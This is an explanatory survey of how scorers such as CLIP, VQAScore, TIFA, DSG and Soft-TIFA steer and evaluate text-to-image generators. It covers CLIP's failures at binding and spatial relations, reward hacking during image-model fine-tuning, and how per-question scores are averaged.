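# How reliably text-defined objectives steer image and other generators

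## Steering a generator with a written description

An image generator is a trained neural network that turns random noise, usually together with a written prompt, into a picture. Suppose someone types "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" and gets four pictures back. One shows a blue cube, one has the sphere on the left, one contains no sphere, and one matches the prompt. A second network, the scorer, computes a number for how well each picture fits the prompt. If the matching picture gets the highest number, a program can select it without anyone looking. The program can also adjust the generator's input, or the generator itself, to raise the number. A number used in either way is a text-defined objective.

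The idea became practical in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, a scorer that people could attach to existing image generators. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) names BigSleep and VQGAN+CLIP as early systems that made pictures this way, without training on pairs of prompts and pictures. The same principle is now also used to train large generators. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, describe reinforcement learning, which here means changing a generator's weights to raise a score, as a standard technique for the last stage of training.

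### From noise to a picture

*Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) surveys half a dozen families of generator. Work on text-defined objectives began largely with one of them, the generative adversarial network (GAN), and has since moved to diffusion and flow models.

A GAN consists of two networks trained together. One generates pictures, the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. After training, only the first network is needed to make pictures. It is a function g that takes a list of numbers ξ, called the latent code, and returns a picture g(ξ). Liu and colleagues mostly use BigGAN, whose latent code combines random Gaussian noise with a vector that selects one of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet photograph collection. BigGAN has no text input, so in a setup like theirs all the information about the cube and the sphere has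 to come through the scorer.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually corrupts pictures with noise. Flow matching is a popular recent formulation of the same idea, and it produces a picture in four steps:

1. The program draws an image of pure random noise and sets a clock t to 1.
2. The network takes the noisy image, the time t and a numerical encoding of the prompt, and returns a velocity, which gives the direction towards the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise.
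3. The program moves the image a little way along that direction. In symbols, x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v, where v is the velocity.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until t reaches 0 and the noise has gone.

McAllister and colleagues take 40 such steps per picture in training. Coarse structure emerges before fine detail, so the side the cube stands on probably settles well before its surface texture does.

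If the program adds no fresh noise during the run, the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. *FlowOpt* (2025) therefore treats the whole run as a function, z₀ = f(z₁, c), from starting noise z₁ and text c to clean sample z₀. Most systems run the flow in a compressed space, and a decoder then turns z₀ into pixels. The starting noise has the same role as the latent code in a GAN, so a method that searches over one can in principle search over the other. The difference is that a text-to-image flow model already takes the prompt as an input, so when a scorer steers the model, the prompt affects the result through both the generator and the score.

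### From a picture to a number

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for pictures and one for text. Both turn their input into vectors of the same length (512 numbers in a common version). OpenAI researchers introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it to predict which caption goes with which image, on 400 million pairs from the internet.

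The training works on batches. Take a batch of N pictures with their N captions. The program computes the similarity s_ij of every picture i to every caption j, N² numbers in all, of which N belong to true pairs. The loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates close competitors. The loss is small when the picture's own caption beats the other captions in the batch. A matching term makes each caption pick out its own picture. Nothing in this procedure grades a caption word by word: a caption only has to fit its picture better than the rivals that happened to land in the same batch, a limitation with consequences for prompts about who stands left of whom.

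The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For a text vector a and an image vector b,

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

so only direction counts, and the lengths drop out. In theory s runs from −1 to 1. In practice Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never observed a negative value and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. They multiply by 2.5 and set any negative value to zero, which stretches the usual range to roughly 0 to 1. Published numbers for generated images are confusing for this reason. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some papers report about 0.75 and others about 0.3 for what amounts to the same measurement, with and without the factor of 2.5. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so even a picture that fits its prompt well has a vector pointing a long way from the text's. For steering, the absolute value hardly matters.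 If the four pictures of cubes and spheres get 0.27, 0.29, 0.24 and 0.31 (invented but realistic figures), the multiplication changes every number and leaves the order alone.

A vision-language model that answers questions about the picture, such as "Is the cube red?", can provide the score instead of CLIP.

### What "without direct supervision" means

Every scorer relies on human judgement. CLIP, for example, learned from what many people chose to write beside their pictures. Steering "without direct supervision" means only that, for training, nobody supplies pictures that correctly answer the prompt or rates pictures this generator has made. In the running example, no one draws the cube and the sphere or marks the good samples.

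A text-to-image model has learned from an enormous number of captioned pictures, some of which may well show red cubes. That training does not count here, because the question is what people add when they steer the model.

Preference reward models, which learn to score images from people's choices between them, are hard to classify as direct or indirect supervision. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones: HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP trained further on human preferences, and ImageReward builds on BLIP, another image-text model. Their supervision is less indirect than CLIP's because people judged which images were better, whereas CLIP's caption writers did not. It is still usually indirect, because the images people judged mostly came from other generators. But the same scorer provides direct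 supervision for a generator whose own images are in the preference data, since people have then rated that generator's outputs.

Other methods are clearly direct. Developers can continue training on a small set of hand-picked good pictures. They can use direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs of images that people have ranked, without a separate scorer. Or they can ask people to compare the generator's fresh outputs during training, which McAllister and colleagues say their method makes feasible because it needs comparatively little data. All of these methods take human time for each new aim, whereas a text-defined objective needs only a written sentence, which is most of its appeal.

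### Three gaps between intent and output

A picture can score well and still disappoint the person who asked for it. The possible reasons are largely unrelated and need different remedies.

**Intent to prompt.** People leave things out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a request for a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more than the food, and the request mentions neither the catalogue nor the wood. They model the value of a description as the weighted share of the wanted details that it contains:

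U = Σ wᵢ χᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the importance of detail i, and χᵢ is 1 if the description contains that detail and 0 otherwise. Say the author of the cube prompt wants four equally important things: a red cube, a blue sphere, the cube on the left, and a photograph instead of a drawing. The prompt covers three, so U is 0.75, and a scorer that reads only the prompt has no way to recover the rest.

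There is decent evidence that this missing quarter is real and partly recoverable. In a study by Pranav M R and colleagues with 76 people and 456 sessions, an assistant that had learned which questions to ask helped users match fixed reference images significantly better, and with fewer questions. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, instead let 128 people choose their own tasks. Their system shows users sets of pictures to choose from. For "an app icon for hiking", the options for the main element are mountains, boots, a backpack or a trail. Users' own ratings of how well the results matched their intention were 19.8% higher than when they wrote prompts by hand. Wen and colleagues also found that the questions helped people form preferences as well as express them, so a user's intent can change during the process. *How Systems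 Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes details that users leave open deliberately from those they haven't considered. The generator is meant to fill in the first kind, but users may discover that they care about the second kind only when they see the picture.

Even if the prompt includes everything that matters, the score may not track how well an image matches it. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs with two captions each, one true and one with a single noun phrase swapped, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the mistakes may come from noise in the captions, since people agree only about 92% of the time on a slightly different version of the task. Still, CLIP made these mistakes on ordinary photographs, with no optimisation involved, and the errors in the captions were fairly obvious.

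The last gap, between score and output, appears when the score is optimised. Liu and colleagues adjusted the latent code of a GAN picture of a dog to raise its CLIP score for "a photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture changed only slightly in colour and still showed a dog. A picture like this, with a high score for a text that people say it does not match, is an adversarial image. When Liu and colleagues instead optimised the average score over randomly altered copies of the picture, the dog turned into a white cat, and the plain CLIP score rose by a similar amount. The altered dog had raised plain CLIP about as much as the cat did and was closer to the starting picture, so the first search ended there.

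That last case is why good accuracy on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of how a scorer will behave under optimisation. Ordinary pictures sample the scorer's errors roughly at random, while an optimiser moves towards any error that raises the score. A stronger optimiser also doesn't fix a bad score, because if the scorer ranks the blue cube above the red one, searching harder will produce blue cubes more reliably.

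### How far the score can move the output

The least intrusive way to use a score is to rank pictures. In best-of-n, the program generates n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score, so the scorer only has to return a number. Every candidate is something the generator would have produced anyway, which limits how much ranking can help or harm. If a fraction p of the generator's pictures get the cube and the sphere right, the chance of at least one good picture among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 20, that chance is 64% if p = 5% and 2% if p = 0.1%. Even a perfect scorer cannot pick a good picture if the generator didn't produce one.

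Searching over latent codes can find codes that random sampling would almost never draw. The weights stay fixed, and the program looks for the code ξ that maximises s(prompt, g(ξ)), typically by following the gradient of the score back through the scorer and the generator. Liu and colleagues argue that this keeps the result within the space of natural images, because the GAN still generates it. That is a real constraint, but their dog example shows that it doesn't guarantee a match to the prompt. The search also has to start from scratch for every prompt.

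Changing the weights removes the constraint. Training now looks for weights θ that maximise the average score over many prompts and many draws of noise:

maximise over θ: E [ R( f_θ(noise; prompt) ) ]

where R is the score. In the picture that McAllister and colleagues give, training bends the flow so that more of the possible starting noises end up in high-scoring regions. This can make correct cubes and spheres common where they had been rare, and the improvement stays in the generator for every later user. So does any damage. They explain why damage is likely. During original training the data constantly hold the whole distribution of pictures in place, but once a score takes over, whatever the score does not measure is free to drift. Their example is a score for legible lettering, which can rise while the overall quality of the image falls. Developers have partial remedies, among them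 limits on how far the weights may take the generator from its starting point.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the score while the result gets worse by the standard the score was meant to represent. Hong and colleagues describe it as a drop in performance on the true objective caused by optimising an imperfect proxy. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) gives a version for images that one can check directly, in which scores increase while people judge the pictures to be worse or find undesirable visual patterns in them.

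The definition needs both parts because a score can rise while the pictures stay the same, which is wasted effort but not reward hacking. The dog that scored as a cat is closer to that case, since the image was adversarial but not obviously worse than the one the search began with. A generator that starts to draw oversaturated colours or duplicated limbs as its score rises is clearly reward hacking, and Hong and colleagues saw both in training.

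The definition also depends on the standard used. Someone who only wants the cube on the left might accept flat, toy-like pictures, but someone who wants a book illustration would not. McAllister and colleagues call the full standard the "true reward" and note that nobody can write it down as a formula, which is why developers use proxies. Reward hacking can't be recognised from the scorer's output alone, because the score is rising. Recognising it takes a person or model that evaluates the pictures and had no part in the optimisation.

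## What image-text similarity can distinguish

A program that steers by a score can only enforce differences that change the score. If two pictures have the same CLIP vector, they get the same score for every prompt, so neither selection nor gradient ascent can favour the one that matches the prompt. A very small difference in score is hardly more useful. Suppose a prompt describes a cube and a sphere of different colours, and swapping those colours changes the score by 0.002, while changing the background changes it by 0.02. The picture with the higher-scoring background then wins, even if its colours are swapped.

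Image-text similarity seems almost unable to distinguish left from right. *ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) paired captions such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" with two computer-rendered pictures, only one of which matched. In six versions of CLIP, the matching picture scored higher in 49% to 52% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. When the captions only listed objects, it scored higher in 94% to 97% of cases. Later models of the same kind have the same problem. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP, a successor to CLIP with a different training loss, on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial captions. SigLIP scored 26%, where guessing gives 25%.

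### Adding up the words

A toy model reproduces this pattern. Take four unit vectors at right angles to one another: r for red, b for blue, c for cube and s for sphere. Suppose both encoders represent a scene or caption by adding the vectors for whatever it contains and rescaling the sum to length 1. Then

"red cube, blue sphere" = (r + c + b + s) / 2

"blue cube, red sphere" = (b + c + r + s) / 2

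These are the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't matter, and their cosine is 1. The vector for a lone red cube is (r + c)/√2. Its cosine with either scene is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71, so the score can't be used to tell which scene contains a red cube.

Other mistakes do lower the score. The vector for a red cube beside a red sphere is (2r + c + s)/√6, which has a cosine of about 0.82 with the full prompt. An optimiser using this score would therefore add a missing sphere or colour, but it would not correct colours that are on the wrong objects.

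Spatial words in an unordered list of a picture's contents also can't show which object is on which side. If the cube is to the left of the sphere, the sphere is to the right of the cube, so the list includes both "left" and "right" in either arrangement.

A missing object also changes the similarity score less when the prompt names many objects. If the objects are unrelated, leaving out one of two lowers an image's score against the full prompt from 1 to 0.71, but leaving out one of eight lowers it only to 0.94. Similarity to any single object's label also falls as 1/√k, where k is the number of unrelated objects in the scene, so it is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real photographs, where CLIP similarity to each label was lower the more labelled objects a photograph contained. Beyond about six to eight objects, images of pure noise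 were about as close to the labels as the photographs.

Researchers call a model a bag of words if it treats its input as an unordered set of concepts. The toy model is one by construction. That doesn't show that CLIP has to be one, but Kang and colleagues claim to have proved something close to that.

### The proof by Kang and colleagues

The proof assumes an ideal encoder that can map any picture or text to any vector of length 1, with similarity measured by the cosine. It also assumes a simplified world with no more objects than the vector space has dimensions, and no object that is a subtype of another. Any object can have any attribute, and each concept has one representative picture and one text. The reasoning is that if no good arrangement of vectors exists even in this world, none exists for the real one.

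Write i(x) for the vector of a picture of x, t(x) for the vector of the text "x", and x_a for object x with attribute a. Kang and colleagues set four conditions:

1. **Content.** A picture of x is closer to "x" than to the name of another object, and a picture of x and y is closer to "x" than to the name of an absent z. Pictures of one object in different colours or places are closer to each other than to pictures of a different object.
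2. **Binding.** Changing an object's attribute changes the vector, and a picture of a red x is closer to "red" than a picture of a blue x is. Two scenes with swapped attributes must not coincide: i(x_a, y_b) · i(x_b, y_a) < 1.
3. **Location.** Moving or rearranging the objects changes the vector, and pictures that share an arrangement are closer than pictures that don't.
4. **Negation.** "Not x" is further from "x" than from other texts, and a picture of x is further from "not x" than from other texts. "Not x" and "not y" are closer to each other than "x" and "y" are, because many pictures fit both negations.

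The argument is that meeting the first condition rules out each of the others. It starts with a lemma about pictures of two objects. Such a picture should be near both of its objects and far from everything else, so Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector v that maximises

v · i(x₁) + v · i(x₂) − Σ_{j≥3} v · i(x_j)

This equals v · (2i(x₁) + 2i(x₂) − S), where S is the sum of all the object vectors. They assume S is roughly zero because vectors in a high-dimensional space point in all directions. The best v is then parallel to i(x₁) + i(x₂), so the vector for a picture of two objects is a rescaled sum, or superposition, of the two objects' vectors.

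Now add colour. The content condition keeps a red cube near other cubes, so its vector must be the cube's vector, slightly shortened, plus a small change for redness. The binding condition pulls that change towards the text "red". Kang and colleagues therefore write

i(x_a) = (1 − δ) i(x) + p t(a)

where δ is small and p is whatever number brings the length back to 1. If the object and the colour are at right angles and δ is 0.1, p is about 0.44. For two objects equally related to the colour, such as a car and a ball, p is the same. Adding the two coloured objects gives, before rescaling,

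(1 − δ)(i(x) + i(y)) + p t(a) + q t(b)

and swapping the colours gives exactly the same expression. The two scenes coincide, which contradicts the binding condition. This is the toy model again, with unequal weights.

For location, the proof uses three pictures of the same two objects. The first has the same position in the frame as the second and the same left-right order as the third, so it should deviate in a direction similar to both. Kang and colleagues place each picture by adding the embeddings of the captions that apply and subtracting those of the captions that don't. This makes the second and third pictures deviate in exactly opposite directions, so the first cannot be similar to both. For negation, a similar maximisation puts "not x" directly opposite "x", so "not chair" is closer to "penguin" than to "not penguin".

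### How much the proof assumes

The conditions are modest. Binding, for instance, only requires that swapped scenes differ at all. Each contradiction arises because the proof goes further and replaces inequalities that many vectors satisfy with a single best vector.

In the superposition lemma, the content condition requires only that, for example, a picture of a cube and a sphere be closer to "cube" than to "cylinder". Many vectors that are not a plain sum satisfy this. The claim that S, the sum of the M object vectors, is near zero is also doubtful. If the vectors are independent random unit vectors, S typically has a length of about √M, so with more than eight objects it is longer than the term the proof keeps. S is exactly zero if the vectors are spread perfectly evenly, with the same angle between every pair, an arrangement that Kang and colleagues use later for negation.

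The more important assumption is that redness adds the same vector to a cube as to a sphere. Suppose instead that every pairing also has a direction of its own:

i(red cube) = αc + βr + γh_rc, with α² + β² + γ² = 1

and likewise for the other pairings, with all the directions at right angles. A scene is still the rescaled sum of its objects, as the lemma demands. A red cube has a cosine of α² with a blue cube and 0 with a plain sphere, so the content condition holds. Its cosine with "red" is β, and a blue cube's is 0, as binding requires. And the two swapped scenes have a cosine of

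α² + β² = 1 − γ²

which is below 1. The content and binding conditions hold together after all. Three shapes and two colours need 11 dimensions for this, and CLIP has at least 512.

Kang and colleagues also add random noise to the vectors and report that the swapped scenes still have a cosine of approximately 1. But if the noise differs between pairings, the cosine is slightly below 1, which is enough to meet the condition. The location argument has a similar gap. If captions that don't apply are left out instead of subtracted, the first picture deviates along t₁ + t₂ + t₃, the second along t₁ + t₂ and the third along t₃. When the three texts are at right angles, the first picture's deviation has a positive cosine with each of the other two.

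So the general claim, that no CLIP-like space can meet the conditions, doesn't follow. The proof does show that binding disappears completely if attributes combine with objects by plain addition, which is a narrower but still useful result. There is also a real difficulty behind the general claim, because the number of pairings grows as the number of objects times the number of attributes, and a few hundred dimensions cannot hold a perpendicular direction for every pairing. Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other, which leaves a smaller margin between right and wrong pairings.

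CLIP's training explains its failures well enough without a geometric explanation. A batch rarely contains both a caption and a version with its words swapped, so CLIP can achieve a low loss by treating captions as bags of words. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, make the same point about negation, since people seldom caption a photograph with what is absent from it. If training is the cause, retraining on the right examples should fix the failures, whereas a geometric obstacle would remain after any retraining.

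### Binding inside each encoder

The best evidence comes from *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), which first confirmed that CLIP often fails to match colours to the right objects. Given a rendered picture and the captions "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube", CLIP scored the true caption higher in 58% of cases. On two collections of coloured animals, the figures were 53% and 50%.

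Koishigarina and colleagues then tested each encoder alone. For each shape, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict that shape's colour from CLIP's unchanged vector, and tested it on two-object combinations absent from the probe's training data. The probes were right 96% of the time on pictures and 100% on captions. Random guessing among eight colours would score 12%, but a probe that knew which two colours were present, and not which object had which, would score about 56%. The researchers also trained encoders that registered colours without binding them to objects, and probes on those scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. CLIP's advantage over these encoders was therefore large for pictures, at 30 percentage points, but only 15 points for captions.

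A search task supports the same conclusion. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and may also contain one red sphere, which only its combination of colour and shape distinguishes from the other objects. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while matching the pictures to captions did no better than chance.

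The construction with pairing directions shows one way that both encoders can contain the binding when the score between them doesn't reflect it. Suppose the picture vectors use directions h_rc, h_bs and so on, and the text vectors use a different set, k_rc, k_bs and so on, with every h perpendicular to every k. Swapped pictures then differ from each other, and so do swapped captions. But the h and k parts contribute nothing to the cosine between a picture and a caption, so each picture scores 1 − γ² with both the right caption and the wrong one. Rotating each k onto the matching h would restore the difference between those scores.

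Koishigarina and colleagues tried almost exactly that, in a method they call LABCLIP. It leaves both encoders as they are and multiplies the text vector by a matrix A before comparing it with the picture:

s = i · (A t)

The matrix starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and is then trained with CLIP's usual contrastive loss, with colour-swapped captions added. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95% for the shapes, and from 53% to 97% and 50% to 94% for the animals. As expected, the cosine between the weights of the picture probes and those of the caption probes also rose, from 0.20 to 0.75 for the shapes.

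A comparison between shapes and photographs supports the explanation from training batches. On the shapes, the matrix learned binding just as well without deliberately swapped captions, probably because there are only 192 combinations, so similar but incorrect captions turn up in a batch by chance. This is unlikely with captions of ordinary photographs. On a test of relations between objects in real photographs, plain CLIP scored 63%, a matrix trained without swapped captions scored 59%, and one trained with them scored 82%.

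The repair has clear limits, though:

- **New pairings.** When Koishigarina and colleagues removed some colour-shape pairs from training altogether, so that no training scene contained a brown cube, for example, accuracy was 1.29%. Retraining all of CLIP on the same data did no better, at 0.25%.
- **Single objects.** A matrix trained on photograph captions lowered accuracy at naming the object in an ImageNet photograph from 56% to 46%.
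- **Spatial relations.** Training on binding did nothing for left and right: accuracy on What'sUp was 31% before and after. A matrix trained on half of the spatial benchmark scored 54% on the other half.

All of these tests used existing pictures and captions, so they don't show whether the improved score would hold up under optimisation.

LABCLIP refutes what Kang and colleagues infer about the real CLIP, though not the proof itself, which describes an ideal arrangement that CLIP's actual vectors need not follow. They argue that retraining CLIP, or learning a better score on top of its vectors, cannot work because swapped scenes land on the same point. If they did, no matrix could separate them. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of repair stayed near chance, but they measured only spatial tasks and trained on synthetic scenes. Since a matrix trained on spatial photographs does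 help, their result probably reflects the training data more than the geometry.

Their remedy discards less information. It compares every word with every patch of the picture, instead of using one vector for each picture and one for each caption, and a small network is trained on the resulting table of cosine similarities. This raised accuracy on What'sUp from 30.5% to 63.7%. Accuracy on a test of colour binding rose from 20.2% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%, so binding remained hard.

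### A direction for "not"

The internal states of CLIP's text encoder also contain information about whether a caption includes a negation. Sammani and colleagues had a language model write a negated version of each of 4,000 photograph captions, then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart from those internal states. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate in all three versions of CLIP they tried. The information lies along a single direction w.

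They then pushed the encoder along that direction whenever a query contained a negation. At each layer, the state h becomes

(1 − α) h + α ‖h‖ w

with α = 0.13 and w scaled to length 1. They tested 900 short queries, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier", on a collection of 25,000 photographs. Without the push, the top-ranked photograph fitted the scene and lacked the unwanted object in 44.9% of cases, according to a separate vision-language model that answered questions about it. With the push, the figure was 54.3%. That is slightly better than a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained on 12 million examples of negation, which reached 53.1%. In a second test with unusual scenes, the share of queries with a correct top result rose from 60% to 80%, but there were only ten queries, so this means two more correct answers.

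A shared direction is also what the negation part of the proof leaves out. Let n be perpendicular to every object's vector, and set

t(not x) = 0.8 n − 0.6 t(x)

If the object vectors are at right angles to each other, "not chair" has a cosine of −0.6 with "chair", 0 with "penguin" and 0.64 with "not penguin". A picture of a chair, placed at t(chair), is further from "not chair" than from "penguin". This construction meets all the requirements under negation without placing "not x" directly opposite "x". The experiment doesn't show everything the construction needs, because w marks that something is negated but doesn't by itself identify what. For a prompt such as "a cube but no sphere", identifying what is negated matters just as much.

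### Winoground and what counts as chance

Much of the evidence about word order comes from *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of 400 items that experts assembled by hand. Each item has two pictures and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, and each describes a different picture. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, illustrates this with "the dog chasing the cat" and "the cat chasing the dog".

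Write s(P, C) for the score of picture P with caption C, where P₁ belongs with C₁ and P₂ with C₂. A model can pass three tests on each item:

- **Text:** each picture scores higher with its own caption, so s(P₁, C₁) > s(P₁, C₂) and s(P₂, C₂) > s(P₂, C₁).
- **Image:** each caption scores higher with its own picture, so s(P₁, C₁) > s(P₂, C₁) and s(P₂, C₂) > s(P₁, C₂).
- **Group:** all four inequalities hold.

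With random scores, passing the text or image test is like winning two coin flips in a row, so chance is 25%. To pass the group test, the two correct pairs must have the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to choose the top two, so chance is 16.7%.

Only the image test resembles steering, where the prompt is fixed and different pictures are scored against it. These models also do worst on it. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports the following percentages for CLIP and two sizes of SigLIP 2, a 2025 model.

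| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 31.25 | 11.00 | 8.75 |
| SigLIP 2 | 37.25 | 13.25 | 10.75 |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 38.75 | 17.00 | 13.25 |

A model that treats captions as bags of words would score below chance. If two captions have almost the same vector, the picture that scores higher with the first will usually score higher with the second, and the model fails the item. Random scores would favor the same picture for both captions less often. Performance is even worse when the pictures are also alike. On a small subset whose pictures come from the same series, *Winoground* reports image-test scores of 0% for CLIP and 91% for people.

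However, Winoground tests more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an earlier analysis that found 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. People score 85.5% on the group test overall, so not all of a model's failures on it are failures of binding.

The group test is also strict in a way that hides some information. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose asking only whether the correct matching has the higher total:

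s(P₁, C₁) + s(P₂, C₂) > s(P₁, C₂) + s(P₂, C₁)

Chance is now 50%, because there are only two possible matchings. A small SigLIP model that passes 10.25% of items on the group test passes 67% on this test. On ColorSwap, a benchmark built from swapped colours, the same change of test raises its pass rate from 30.33% to 88%. Any advantage one picture has with both captions cancels out of the inequality, as does any advantage one caption has with both pictures. The remaining part of the score depends on word order and is evidently weak but present.

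Zhu and colleagues conclude that the standard test underestimates the models. For steering, the low figure is still the relevant one if the program ranks pictures by their plain score, since nothing then cancels a picture's general advantage. But the inequality can be rearranged:

s(P₁, C₁) − s(P₁, C₂) > s(P₂, C₁) − s(P₂, C₂)

If someone supplies the swapped prompt, a program can take any candidate picture's score for the original prompt and subtract its score for the swapped one. On Winoground, choosing the picture with the larger difference would select the right one of the two 67% of the time.

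## Scores that question the image

Subtracting the score of a swapped prompt helps only when someone knows in advance which mistake to guard against. A more direct check is to ask a vision-language model questions about the image. The model processes the image and the words together, so its answer to "Is the cube red?" can depend on which object is red. Some scores come from a single question about the whole prompt, while others combine the answers to several questions about its parts.

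### One question about the whole prompt

Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, introduced the simplest score of this kind, VQAScore (VQA stands for visual question answering). The program puts the prompt into a fixed template: Does this figure show "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere"? Please answer yes or no. The model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

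VQAScore(image, text) = P("Yes" | image, question(text))

The model doesn't have to write out an answer, because the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". This makes it possible to rank two pictures that would both get a "yes", since one might have a probability of 0.62 and the other 0.97.

Lin and colleagues ran VQAScore on existing open models and on one they trained, CLIP-FlanT5. On Winoground's image test, the one that resembles steering, CLIP passed 11.5% of items, VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 passed 57.5%, and people passed 88.5%. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) used the same question with Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model, and got 82.8%. So CLIP's weakness with word order mostly doesn't carry over to current question-answering models.

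CLIP-FlanT5 uses CLIP's image encoder, which fits the earlier finding that CLIP's image vectors contain information about binding that the cosine doesn't use. The comparison isn't exact, because CLIP-FlanT5 receives a set of vectors for each image instead of a single summary vector.

### Splitting the prompt

A single probability doesn't show what went wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, addressed this by having a language model, GPT-3, list the elements of the prompt and write two questions about each. For "a photo of three dogs", the element "three" leads to "Are there three dogs?" and "How many dogs are there?", the second with a choice of numbers. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards any question on which the two models disagree. A vision-language model then answers the rest from the picture. The score is the share of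 answers that match the expected ones:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[answerᵢ = expectedᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

The questions often overlap. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, asked experts to check the questions for 30 prompts, and the experts considered only 65.4% of TIFA's questions unique. A duplicate counts the same requirement twice. Cho and colleagues' own method, usually shortened to DSG, first breaks the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, then records which statements depend on others. For the running example, the questions would be:

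1. Is there a cube?
2. Is there a sphere?
3. Is the cube red? (depends on 1)
4. Is the sphere blue? (depends on 2)
5. Is the cube to the left of the sphere? (depends on 1 and 2)

If the model answers "no" to question 2, the program skips questions 4 and 5. Without this rule, vision-language models sometimes answer that a picture contains no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. The experts judged 97.5% of DSG's questions unique, and 96.5% of them asked about only one fact.

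TIFA and DSG both reduce each answer to right or wrong. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, introduced Soft-TIFA together with a benchmark of 800 prompts. Soft-TIFA keeps the separate questions but uses the probability of each correct answer, as VQAScore does. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), the released version gets these probabilities from Qwen3-VL-8B and combines them with a geometric mean. For K questions with probabilities p₁ to p_K,

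Soft-TIFA = exp( (1/K) Σ log p_k ) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_K)^(1/K)

*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) gives the same formula but raises any probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰ to that value, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Averaging the answers

Suppose a prompt has four requirements, and the probabilities of the correct answers are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.02. The picture almost certainly fails one of them. The arithmetic mean is 0.72 and the geometric mean is 0.36.

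If a second picture has a probability of 0.70 for every requirement, both of its means are 0.70. The picture with the obvious failure scores slightly higher than this one on the arithmetic mean and far lower on the geometric mean. If the author of the prompt needs all four things, the geometric mean represents the prompt better, because near-certainty about three requirements can't make up for failing the fourth. The arithmetic mean is closer to a measure of how much of the prompt the picture satisfies, which is useful for tracking a generator's progress. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both.

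The two means also respond differently when a single score improves. Raising the score of 0.02 to 0.03 adds about 0.04 to the geometric mean, while raising a score of 0.95 to 0.96 adds about 0.001. Either change adds 0.0025 to the arithmetic mean. So an optimiser using the geometric mean gains most by improving the score for the failed requirement.

That sensitivity can make the score misleading. If the failed requirement had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the geometric mean would drop from 0.36 to 0.10, although the answer is a confident "no" in both cases. One mistaken answer can also give a good picture a low score. A single failure still lowers the geometric mean less when the prompt is long. With seven answers of 0.95 and one of 0.02, the mean is 0.59, so an image with one failure would reach a fixed pass mark more easily if its prompt had more requirements.

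### When the right answer is "no"

DSG and Soft-TIFA count "yes" as the correct answer to every question. Ramos and colleagues call this the fixed-yes assumption, and it fails for a prompt such as "a street with no cars". Suppose the questions are "Is there a street?" and "Are there cars?". With invented but plausible probabilities, images of an empty street and a busy one would score as follows.

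| | Empty street | Street with cars |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) for "Is there a street?" | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| P(yes) for "Are there cars?" | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Mean score if "yes" is always right | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Mean score under DEPICT's agreement rule | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The fixed-yes method scores the wrong picture, the busy street, much higher than the empty one, and an optimiser would add cars to raise the score. A geometric mean widens the gap, lowering the empty street's score to 0.17 while the busy street's stays at 0.97.

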